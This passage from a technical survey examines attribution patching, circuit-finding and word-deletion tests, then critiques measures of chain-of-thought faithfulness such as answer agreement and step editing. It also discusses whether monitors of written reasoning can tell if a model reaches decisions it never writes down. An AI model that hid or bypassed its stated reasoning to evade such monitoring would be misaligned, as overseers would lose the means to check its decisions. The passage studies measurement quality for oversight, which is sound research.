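Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. If a patch changes a component's activation by δ, the estimated effect is the gradient with respect to that activation multiplied by δ. One backward pass gives the estimates for all components, but they can be inaccurate unless the change is very small, and patches rarely are. In the example above, the estimate would be 5 points and the true effect 59.

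Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with second derivatives:

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation, describes how the gradient changes. Calculating the whole matrix would take far too much compute, but the product Hδ takes only one additional backward pass. With the correction, the calculation takes about three times as much compute as attribution patching.

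Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A high score means the original estimate may be unreliable. In the example, the correction adds 12 points, so the score is about 2.4, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. The corrected estimate is still only 17 points, because the curve bends too much for two derivatives at one point to describe it.

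The correction does nothing on a completely flat stretch. At x = 2, the second derivative of min(1, x) is also 0, so the corrected effect of deleting x is still 0. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version can handle such cases because it divides the patch into equal steps and recalculates both derivatives at each one. With five steps from 2 down to 0, the slope is 1 at the last two, so the estimated fall is 0.8, close to the true fall of 1.

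They tested these methods on 14 combinations of models and tasks. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
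| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% in all five models even with five steps, so corrected estimates are not an adequate substitute for exact patching for this task.

These errors can change which components appear to matter. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that detect repeated names had a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score flagged this head, but the score is a rough screening tool. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but about two thirds of the flags were false alarms.

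With ten steps, integrated gradients estimated patching effects about as accurately as the five-step correction on most of the tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. But applying integrated gradients to each head separately would take about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

### Checking estimates against exact patches

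A common precaution is to run exact patches for the components with the largest estimates. This removes false positives but misses components whose estimates are close to zero because of saturation. *AtP* suggests also patching random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used exact patches on some components to correct the estimates for the rest. They made 256 exact measurements per layer, some on a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and the others on the components with the largest estimates. They then shifted all unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components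 with the largest estimates.

The sample used to calculate the shift has to be representative. Using the components with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings. Because every unmeasured component gets the same shift, the method corrects the typical error but does little for a single important component that saturation has hidden.

### Finding circuits

Researchers also use gradients to find circuits, the small sets of connections that carry out a task. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing each one exactly is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores them all with a single gradient calculation. Its variant EAP-IG averages the gradient along a straight path between the clean and corrupted activations.

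In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient along such a path, for one connection in the name task, was close to zero in the first and last fifths. Each step of their method, EAP-GP, follows the direction that moves the model's output fastest towards its corrupted value, much like the path in *IG2*. To evaluate a circuit, they corrupted all connections outside it and calculated the normalised recovery of the original score. The table shows the results for circuits that kept 2.5% of GPT-2 small's connections.

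| Name task | Recovery | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s |

The gain of almost 18 points depends heavily on the setting. When the circuits kept 1.9% of the connections instead, EAP-GP and EAP-IG tied at about 65%. In GPT-2 XL, a model about 13 times larger, the three methods' circuits recovered 82.3%, 81.3% and 83.0% when they kept 2.4% of the connections.

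Some comparisons also had little headroom. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, all three methods recovered more than 96% at the 2.5% setting. The paper reports this comparison twice, once with EAP-GP ahead (99.8% against 97.6%) and once with EAP-IG ahead (99.5% against 99.0%). Differences this small are poor evidence that either method handles saturation better.

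### Testing attributions by deleting words

Researchers often test attributions by deleting the words that an attribution method ranks highest. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models' decisions, popularised two such measures:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the important words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(important words only).

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on the important words, and low sufficiency, because those words are enough on their own to produce it.

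Both measures depend on the model's starting confidence. The probability cannot fall by more than its starting value, so a model that gives its answer a probability of 55% cannot have a comprehensiveness above 0.55. High confidence can also keep the score low. Deleting a word that contributes 2 to the log-odds of the answer lowers a probability of 73% by 46 points, but a probability of 99% by only 6.

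Comprehensiveness scores also depend on how a model combines its inputs. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compared two linear models with four inputs, whose true attributions are known. They used a version of comprehensiveness that deletes all inputs one by one, from most to least important, and averages the drop in output over all steps. The model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scored 0.75, and the one with weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 scored 0.90. Both explanations were perfect, but the second model scored higher because it relied on fewer inputs.

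Redundancy lowers the best possible score further. Edin and colleagues built a model that outputs 0.7 if at least one of two words is present, and adds 0.3 if at least one of two other words is present. Deleting any one word leaves the output unchanged, as with min(1, x₁ + x₂), and no ranking of the words scores above 0.6. If the model instead requires both words of each pair, the best possible score is 0.925.

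### What normalising the scores can repair

In an early correction, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) rescales both measures using the null difference, which is the difference between the model's output on the full text and its output on an empty one. In a dataset of online comments, explanations for the label "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty explanation. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also normalises with a blank input. But if a model's output is nearly the same for the blank text as for the full text, this rescaling has the same small-denominator problem as normalised recovery.

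Edin and colleagues instead search for the orders of deletion that give the lowest and highest possible scores for each model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Both linear models then get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one real model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

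Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between raw and normalised sufficiency was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Raw scores may therefore be adequate for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that used raw scores to compare models.

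Checking every order is impossible for long texts, because even ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The search took about a minute for a 100-word text, but on one news dataset it had to keep 1,000 orders instead of 5 before the limits stabilised. If the search misses the best order, the upper limit is too low and the normalised score is too high.

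The lowest and highest possible scores can also be equal. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), deleting the inputs in either order gives drops of 0 and then 1, so both scores are 0.5 and the normalised score is 0/0. The test cannot distinguish an attribution of 0.5 to each input from one that gives all the credit to x₁.

Normalising also does not correct for general disruption. As with ablation, part of the drop after deleting words may occur because texts with missing words look unlike anything the model normally reads. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far this can distort the raw scores. It added a procedure that detects whether a text is complete or cut down and changes the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical evidence, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based explanations and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen ones,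 while the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) stayed at 58.2.

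## Comparing answers with and without written reasoning

The simplest way to test the effect of removing a model's written reasoning is to ask each question twice, with and without a chain of thought, and count how often the answers match. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this agreement rate to compare models of different sizes. They treated a high rate as a sign of low faithfulness, because reasoning that never changes the answer probably did not produce it.

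Lanham and colleagues started with more elaborate tests, such as cutting the reasoning short, on a model with 175 billion parameters. The agreement rate, or how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, ranked the tasks in nearly the same order and needed much less computation, so they used it to compare models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of eight multiple-choice tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer most often, and both smaller and larger models changed theirs less. The researchers concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task only if they are capable enough but not too capable. They suspected that the smaller models could not yet use a chain of thought and that the larger ones often no longer needed it.

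Agreement therefore forms a V when plotted against model size. But simple arithmetic can produce both arms of a V, even if the models don't differ in how much they rely on their reasoning.

### How often guesses agree

Suppose a model knows none of the answers and guesses among four options. If it picks each letter equally often, two independent guesses, one with written reasoning and one without, agree 4 × 0.25² = 25% of the time. If it picks A 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other letters, they agree 0.9² + 3 × 0.033² = 81% of the time. Both models have an accuracy of about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and neither benefits from its reasoning, but the second scores more than three times as high on a measure that treats agreement as unfaithfulness.

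Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, where letter bias cannot occur because the model has to write out a number. Agreement rose with model size, and there was no left arm. This fits the idea that letter bias produced the left arm on the multiple-choice tasks, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had to leave out their two smallest models, which often failed to give a whole number. Addition also has a floor problem, because a model receives a perfect faithfulness score if it gets every sum wrong both with and without written reasoning but gives a different wrong answer each time.

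### How often good answers agree

Now suppose that a model scores 95% without reasoning and 97% with it. It makes errors on 5% of the questions in one run and 3% in the other, so at least 92% of the questions have no error in either run. Two right answers to the same question are the same answer, so agreement cannot fall below 92%, whatever the model does with its reasoning. Agreement also cannot exceed 98%, because the accuracies differ by two points and some answers must have changed to produce that difference. For accuracies p and q,

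p + q − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

If p and q add up to at least 1, the distance between these limits is twice the error rate of the more accurate run. The agreement rate therefore adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies when either run is nearly perfect.

The limits matter for the 175-billion-parameter model in the 2023 study. The last column follows from the two accuracies.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Most answers that could change |
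|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 78% |
| MMLU (exams) | 68% | 71% | 61% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 71% | 66% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 34% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 22% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 8% |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on each of the last three tasks. The ceiling made a higher figure impossible on ARC-Easy, but about a third of the answers on OpenBookQA could have changed, so the ceiling does not fully explain the result there.

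Agreement rises with accuracy well before it reaches these limits. If a model's two answers to a four-option question are unrelated, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the expected agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3.

Suppose a model answers four-option questions with and without written reasoning, and is equally accurate in both runs. If the two answers were independent and wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, they would agree 25% of the time at chance accuracy, 41% at 60% accuracy, 65% at 80% and 90% at 95%. Real answers usually agree more often, partly because the same questions tend to be hard for the model in both runs.

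### The test on open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on the same eight benchmarks with three families of openly available models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with a larger relative, FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO, a set of small models trained further on human preferences. The Pythia models produced a V like the one from 2023, but with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The table shows their results on MMLU. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the options between the two runs and counted matching answers instead of matching letters.

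| Pythia DPO | Accuracy with reasoning | Agreement, same order | Agreement, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 29.0% | 98.8% | 23.8% |
| 160 million | 26.4% | 99.5% | 25.3% |
| 410 million | 25.0% | 84.4% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion | 25.4% | 31.6% | 25.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 24.2% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 26.3% | 34.1% | 21.0% |

All six models score close to chance, so capability cannot explain either side of this V-shaped pattern. The smallest models almost always chose the same letter. This is clear on TruthfulQA, where the right answer is always A in the original order. With that order and no reasoning, the 70-million-parameter model scored 100% and the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.8%. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, the two models scored 26.0% and 23.4%.

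They could not check the models from the 2023 study for letter bias because those models are proprietary, so the left arm of the original V may have had another cause.

In the Llama 2 family, which scores well above chance on most of the benchmarks, agreement generally rose with size. Bentham and colleagues read this as support for the 2023 finding that larger models give less faithful reasoning. But the rise on ARC-Easy is about what accuracy alone would produce:

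| Llama 2 | Agreement | Expected if answers are unrelated | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75.5% | 57.2% | 43% |
| 13 billion | 83.7% | 71.7% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 91.1% | 84.8% | 41% |

The third column applies the formula for unrelated answers to each model's two accuracies. The last column treats that figure as the floor and gives the share of the headroom above it that agreement fills, much like Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. This share hardly changes with model size. The same calculation gives 44%, 44% and 42% on ARC-Challenge, and 37%, 37% and 35% on OpenBookQA. The share varied more on other tasks, rising from 34% to 42% on LogiQA and falling from 39% to 27% on MMLU between the smallest and largest models, so there is no consistent trend towards less faithful reasoning.

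The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend on their own, and some of their results look wrong. For ARC-Easy in its original order, the paper lists the same two accuracies and the same agreement rate, to two decimal places, for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters.

### A correlation built into the formula

To correct for letter bias, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without reasoning, the second time with the options shuffled, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the agreement rate by this number:

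normalised unfaithfulness = agreement / same-letter rate.

The V-shaped curve for the Pythia models became much flatter. Across all models and tasks, the R² between accuracy and the measure rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues took this strong correlation as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all, since it would rate nearly every more accurate model as less faithful.

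Agreement and accuracy may still have been related despite the low R² before normalisation. A V-shaped relationship can be clear yet show almost no linear correlation, because agreement is high at both ends.

The high R² afterwards is largely a product of the formula. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-option questions, with or without reasoning, and guesses the rest. Let b be the rate at which two of its guesses land on the same letter, which is 0.25 without letter bias and 0.81 in the example above. Then

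agreement = k + (1 − k)b

same-letter rate = k/4 + (1 − k)b.

The two lines differ because a model that can identify the correct answer still chooses it after it moves, and it keeps the same letter only a quarter of the time. If k is 0, the model is at chance, both lines equal b, and the normalised score is 1, however biased the model is. If k is 1, the model is always correct, so agreement is 1, the same-letter rate is 1/4, and the score is 4.

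Without letter bias, the same-letter rate is always 1/4 in this example, so the normalised score is exactly four times the accuracy and the R² would be 1. If reasoning mattered more, so that the answers with and without it were unrelated, the R² would still be 0.94 for models with accuracies spread evenly from 25% to 100% and equal accuracy in both runs. The correlation is therefore strong whether the reasoning changes nothing or makes the two answers unrelated.

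The published results fit this account fairly well. The same-letter rate plotted by Bentham and colleagues fell as models got larger. Their experiment with a different order of options in each run allows a more precise check. Letter bias cannot raise agreement there, so the example predicts that agreement will equal accuracy. For the three Llama 2 models on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, agreement was 1.8 to 3.8 points below accuracy with reasoning. Over all models and tasks, the R² between agreement and accuracy was 0.862, higher than after normalisation. Agreement therefore also follows accuracy closely when letter bias is removed by changing the option order, so dividing by the same-letter rate is not the only source of the correlation.

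The exceptions are more informative about reasoning. On LogiQA, the largest Llama 2 model had an accuracy of 38.9% but gave the same answer with and without reasoning 52.7% of the time, so it often repeated the same wrong answer. On AQuA, reasoning raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 38.2%. The two answers agreed 24.4% of the time, close to the 21% or so expected from unrelated answers to questions with five options. Here the answer depended on the reasoning, since the model was close to guessing without it.

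Bentham and colleagues are right to warn against using this measure for faithfulness, but the limits on agreement support their warning better than the R² of 0.74 does. Because this correlation arises under opposite assumptions about reasoning, it cannot show whether capable models reason less faithfully.

### Reasoning that a model does not need

The measure still has a reasonable defence. A model that gets 96% of the questions right without written reasoning does not need it to answer those questions, and this is a property of the model, not only an effect of the scale. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is certain. They see no strong reason to trust such reasoning as an explanation, although they add that it can still be faithful.

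Later work supports the idea that models often settle on an answer early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes cases where the answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five reasoning models for trial answers at each step. Between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. Some of that text may have been useful checking, but it did not change the final answer.

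This comparison matters for safety because people who monitor a model's reasoning want to know whether it could reach a harmful decision without writing anything down. A high agreement rate on an easy task is a sign that the model could reach the same answers without written reasoning.

The agreement rate compares answers from two separate runs, one with written reasoning and one without. It therefore measures whether the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer, and a high rate does not establish that the model ignored the reasoning it wrote. Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart can also calculate it on paper, and an error on the paper may then lead to a wrong answer. Tests that edit single steps of the reasoning come closer to measuring whether the model used it.

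In a public discussion of the 2023 paper, one of the researchers similarly wrote that the results showed less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, but did not clearly show that faithfulness declines with size. The researcher said the weaker evidence was partly a predictable result of the measure's design. The tasks had only one right answer, and the measure depends on models making mistakes, so it works less well on models that rarely make them.

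A reader suggested comparing models of different sizes at the same level of performance. The researchers agreed that performance was a confounder but warned that the measure becomes noisier as performance improves, so even this comparison eventually becomes unreliable. Another proposal was to use training checkpoints, so that a large model early in training could match the performance of a fully trained small one. One reply questioned whether the answer would matter much for safety, where people mostly care about size as a proxy for the best performance they can get.

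The tables from Bentham and colleagues include at least one pair of models with similar accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, FLAN-T5 with 2.85 billion parameters scored 63.9% without reasoning and 61.7% with it, and Llama 2 with 13 billion scored 62.4% and 63.1%. Their agreement rates were 62.3% and 68.6%, respectively. Accuracy cannot explain this difference, but we cannot attribute it to size either, because the models also differ in design and training.

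A difference between answers with and without reasoning could even come from chance variation in the reasoning. Both studies generated the chains of thought with some randomness, so a model might give different answers in two runs that both used reasoning. A suitable null control would compare two such runs. If they agree 80% of the time, then 80% agreement between runs with and without reasoning is no evidence that the reasoning mattered. Lanham and colleagues plotted such a baseline for a test that paraphrased the reasoning, but not for their comparison of model sizes.

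### Models that solve more without writing

As models improve, their accuracy reaches the upper limit on more tasks. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 77 LSAT questions to two models with their thinking phase switched on and off. GPT-5 scored 98.7% with thinking and 93.5% without, and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.7% and 90.9%. These accuracies imply that GPT-5 changed between four and six of its 77 answers and Claude Opus 4 between six and eight, so counting the changed answers can add very little information.

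The gains from reasoning are also small on some harder tests. *ActuBench* (2026) compared six pairs of models on difficult multiple-choice questions for actuaries, and reasoning mode added about 3.5 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 85% to 98%, so its answers with and without reasoning agreed on between 83% and 87% of questions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on four character-manipulation tasks where scores were already close to the maximum.

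Harder tasks make written reasoning necessary, but they can also push the agreement rate between answers with and without it to its floor. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to track four letters as they swapped places between boxes. With four or more swaps, even the largest models, with up to 14 billion parameters, scored at the chance level of about 4% when they had to answer directly. With written steps, Qwen3-14B got 99.7% right on problems with 24 swaps. Its direct and reasoned answers can therefore agree only about 4% of the time. This low agreement correctly suggests that the model needs its reasoning, but that was already clear from the accuracies.

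Which problems are easy also depends on the model. With only two swaps, direct accuracy rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 chat model to 58% in the largest. Xin expects that as direct accuracy continues to rise, models will rely less on written steps for problems this short. But if accuracy with reasoning stayed near 100%, the agreement rate would almost equal direct accuracy, so it would rise whether or not models relied less on written steps.

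Newer models also make it harder to obtain an answer without reasoning. Many let users turn off their thinking mode, but Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that this often moves the reasoning into the ordinary reply. Across six models with thinking mode off, 45.57% of replies to multiple-choice questions still contained visible reasoning. Telling the models to answer directly, without reasoning, lowered this to 5.39%. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same instruction lowered the share only from 99.69% to 62.00%. Researchers who treat such replies as answers without reasoning are partly comparing reasoning with reasoning, so they may overestimate how often the answers agree and underestimate how much reasoning helps.

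The 2023 and 2024 studies avoided this on multiple-choice questions by making the model choose a letter immediately. Lei and colleagues did something similar with four newer models by starting each reply so that the answer had to come first. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 77.68% with thinking merely switched off to 59.93%, and on open-ended problems from 83.78% to 32.76%. This leaves more room for reasoning to raise accuracy, but some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since models sometimes left the answer box empty or put their reasoning inside it.

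## Editing reasoning steps on easy and hard problems

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning, and not only whether it needs that reasoning, by putting an error into one step and checking whether the final answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) did this mainly with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They concluded that the answer depends more on the written steps when the task is harder for the model.

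Their questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Suppose a step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8, and the edited version adds 7 to 5 and gets 12. The model might continue with 12 and reach a wrong answer (error propagation), point out that the number in the problem was 3 (self-correction), or continue with 8 without comment (silent bypass).

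| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before editing | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

### The edit or the task

The three columns are not directly comparable because the GSM8K edits changed a number or an operator, while the MMLU and BBH edits inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is right. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BBH as the hard task.

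| Error propagation | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit did more damage on the harder task. The kind of edit also mattered more there, making a difference of 46 points, compared with less than 3 on GSM8K. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The data don't seem to support such a clean split. The hardest of the regression's four difficulty levels, multistep arithmetic, contained only numerical edits, so the two factors cannot be separated at that level. With false claims, the same task had one of the lowest rates of error propagation in BBH.

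The rise from 3.9% to 64.5%, which the paper describes as 16-fold, also compares different kinds of edits. Most numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator, and only 2.6% of those errors propagated. When the edit changed a number, as in the multistep arithmetic test, 8.6% of errors propagated. For number changes alone, the rise is from 8.6% to 64.5%, or about 7.5-fold, which is still large.

Comparisons that hold the edits fixed are more convincing. Each of the five types of false claim propagated more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where the format is also the same, the propagation rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

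### Checks on the labels

A language model classified each recovered answer as a self-correction or a silent bypass, and its classifications depended heavily on the prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of recovered answers classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The last two rows of the first table are therefore weak evidence of how the tested model recovered.

Error propagation is a more stable label because it requires a wrong final answer. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed on this label every time. Their labels matched the paper's in 96.2% of cases. The mismatches were all in BBH, where the answer-extraction software sometimes picked up a stray letter "A" and counted a right answer as wrong. The two people confirmed only 21 of 35 BBH continuations that the paper had labelled as error propagation.

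If that share held throughout BBH, BBH's rate would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, close to MMLU's 22.3%. In a small random sample, human labelers marked error propagation in 6 of 25 BBH continuations and 4 of 27 MMLU continuations, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jia and Mu therefore treat the differences between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence. The arithmetic results avoid this scoring problem because the software compared numbers.

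### Two other models

The same test on two other models gave mixed support for the link with difficulty. Each cell shows accuracy before editing, then error propagation.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

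Errors propagate more often in Llama than in Gemma on every task, but the tasks rank in the same order. Accuracy alone does not predict how often errors propagate. Llama was slightly less accurate on GSM8K than Gemma was on BBH, yet its errors propagated less than a third as often.

Errors rarely propagated in the DeepSeek model, despite its low accuracy. It had learned from the written reasoning of a much larger model, and Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught it to check its work. Alternatively, the edits may have come too late to matter. The model writes a long thinking section before its numbered solution, and the researchers edited only the solution, when the model may already have worked out the answer. They also required at least four numbered steps, which excluded many of its easier MMLU answers.

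### Repairing an error and failing without one

Jia and Mu call reasoning on easy tasks "decorative" because inserting errors into it seldom changes the answer. But a right answer does not show that the model ignored the edited step. The model could still see the question, so a strong model could read the step, notice that it contradicts the question, and continue with the right number without mentioning the error.

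*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test that hides the question, leaving the model with only the corrupted reasoning. A model that still answers correctly must have used the remaining text to repair the error. If it recovered when the question was visible but fails now, the earlier recovery probably relied on the question.

Hard tasks have the reverse problem, because a weak model may go wrong even without an inserted error. Jia and Mu report no continuations from uncorrupted or paraphrased prefixes (a prefix is the part of the reasoning before the cut), so we don't know how many of the wrong answers the errors caused. The null control needs either random sampling or a harmless rewording of the step, because the model always chose the most probable next token and would reproduce its original answer if rerun on the original prefix.

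Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses, and any disturbance makes it guess again on the questions where it guessed. If its accuracy is a, then (1 − a)/(4a) of its right answers will turn wrong whatever the edit says, so the floor could be that high. The last column below gives the rates Jia and Mu observed.

| MMLU subject | Accuracy | Expected from guessing again | Observed |
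|---|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 2% | 7.5% |
| High-school biology | 88% | 3% | 13.9% |
| High-school physics | 67% | 12% | 35.2% |
| Formal logic | 48% | 27% | 40.7% |
| College mathematics | 36% | 44% | 52.2% |

The assumption is extreme, since the steps before the edit would often lead the model back to the same guess. But if it were true, the excess over guessing would be largest for high-school physics and about as small for college mathematics as for the easiest subjects. Testing harmless rewordings would separate the effect of the inserted errors from that of fragile answers. If rewordings caused almost no errors in college mathematics, the 52.2% would mostly reflect the inserted errors, whereas if they caused errors 40% of the time, most of the trend across subjects would reflect fragile answers.

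Jia and Mu tried to rule out this kind of explanation by varying the size of the numerical error. In multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and doubling it led to one 66.4% of the time. These results cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the size of the error would make little difference whether the model followed the edited number or was derailed by any disturbance. Their word counts are more useful. On MMLU, wrong continuations reused 3.8% of the tokens found only in the edited step, compared with 1.9% for silent bypass, so at least some of the errors probably came from the edit.

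Other researchers have run the kind of continuation missing here. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to competition problems at ten points, sampled 16 continuations from each unedited prefix, and compared their success with that of attempts from the question alone. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tested recovery from wrong reasoning on 131 mathematics problems. Each of its five models had answered every one of these problems both correctly and incorrectly across 32 attempts, so each had room both to recover and to fail.

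### Edits that state an answer

Some edits test whether a model copies an answer rather than whether it follows the reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete solutions to GSM8K problems, most of which end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

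This may explain some of the differences between Jia and Mu's edits. On MMLU, the error propagated 31.0% of the time when the inserted text confidently asserted a wrong answer, but only 8.5% of the time when it contradicted a fact. In a more extreme example, Llama wrote nothing more after 97.7% of the false claims on GSM8K, apparently because it took the claim as its final answer. Jia and Mu leave this result out of their main comparison.

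Copying also depends on model size. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. A study that used such edits could wrongly conclude that larger models use their reasoning less. Garcia also recommends checking first that a model does clearly better with the reasoning than with the question alone. Otherwise, its answer may stay the same after an edit because it can answer from the question.

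### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the share of answers that changed ranged from 1.4% for Kimi-K2.5 to 92.5% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Results on the same benchmark can therefore be very low or very high, depending on the model.

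Reasoning can be useful even when the share is low. Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of the GSM8K problems correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it. Deleting one sentence probably had little effect because others contained the same information. If the model writes that 5 + 3 = 8 in one sentence and doubles 8 to get 16 in the next, it can continue from the second sentence alone. Jia and Mu's test avoids this problem by deleting everything after the edited step.

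Redundancy can explain even the lowest scores, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that it cannot. They say it would take at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning to explain why GPT-5.4's answers changed after only 0.1% of deletions on a sentiment task. Two are enough, because if either line alone leads to the answer, deleting one sentence never changes it, just as removing one input never changes min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1).

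The highest scores have a different problem. On the same sentiment task, which has two possible answers, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88.3% of deletions. When given a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned to the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing would produce about 50% on both measures. One plausible explanation is that many replies contained no valid answer and the software counted them as changes. Rerunning the models with their complete reasoning would show how often answers change when nothing is deleted.

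### Patching the stated steps

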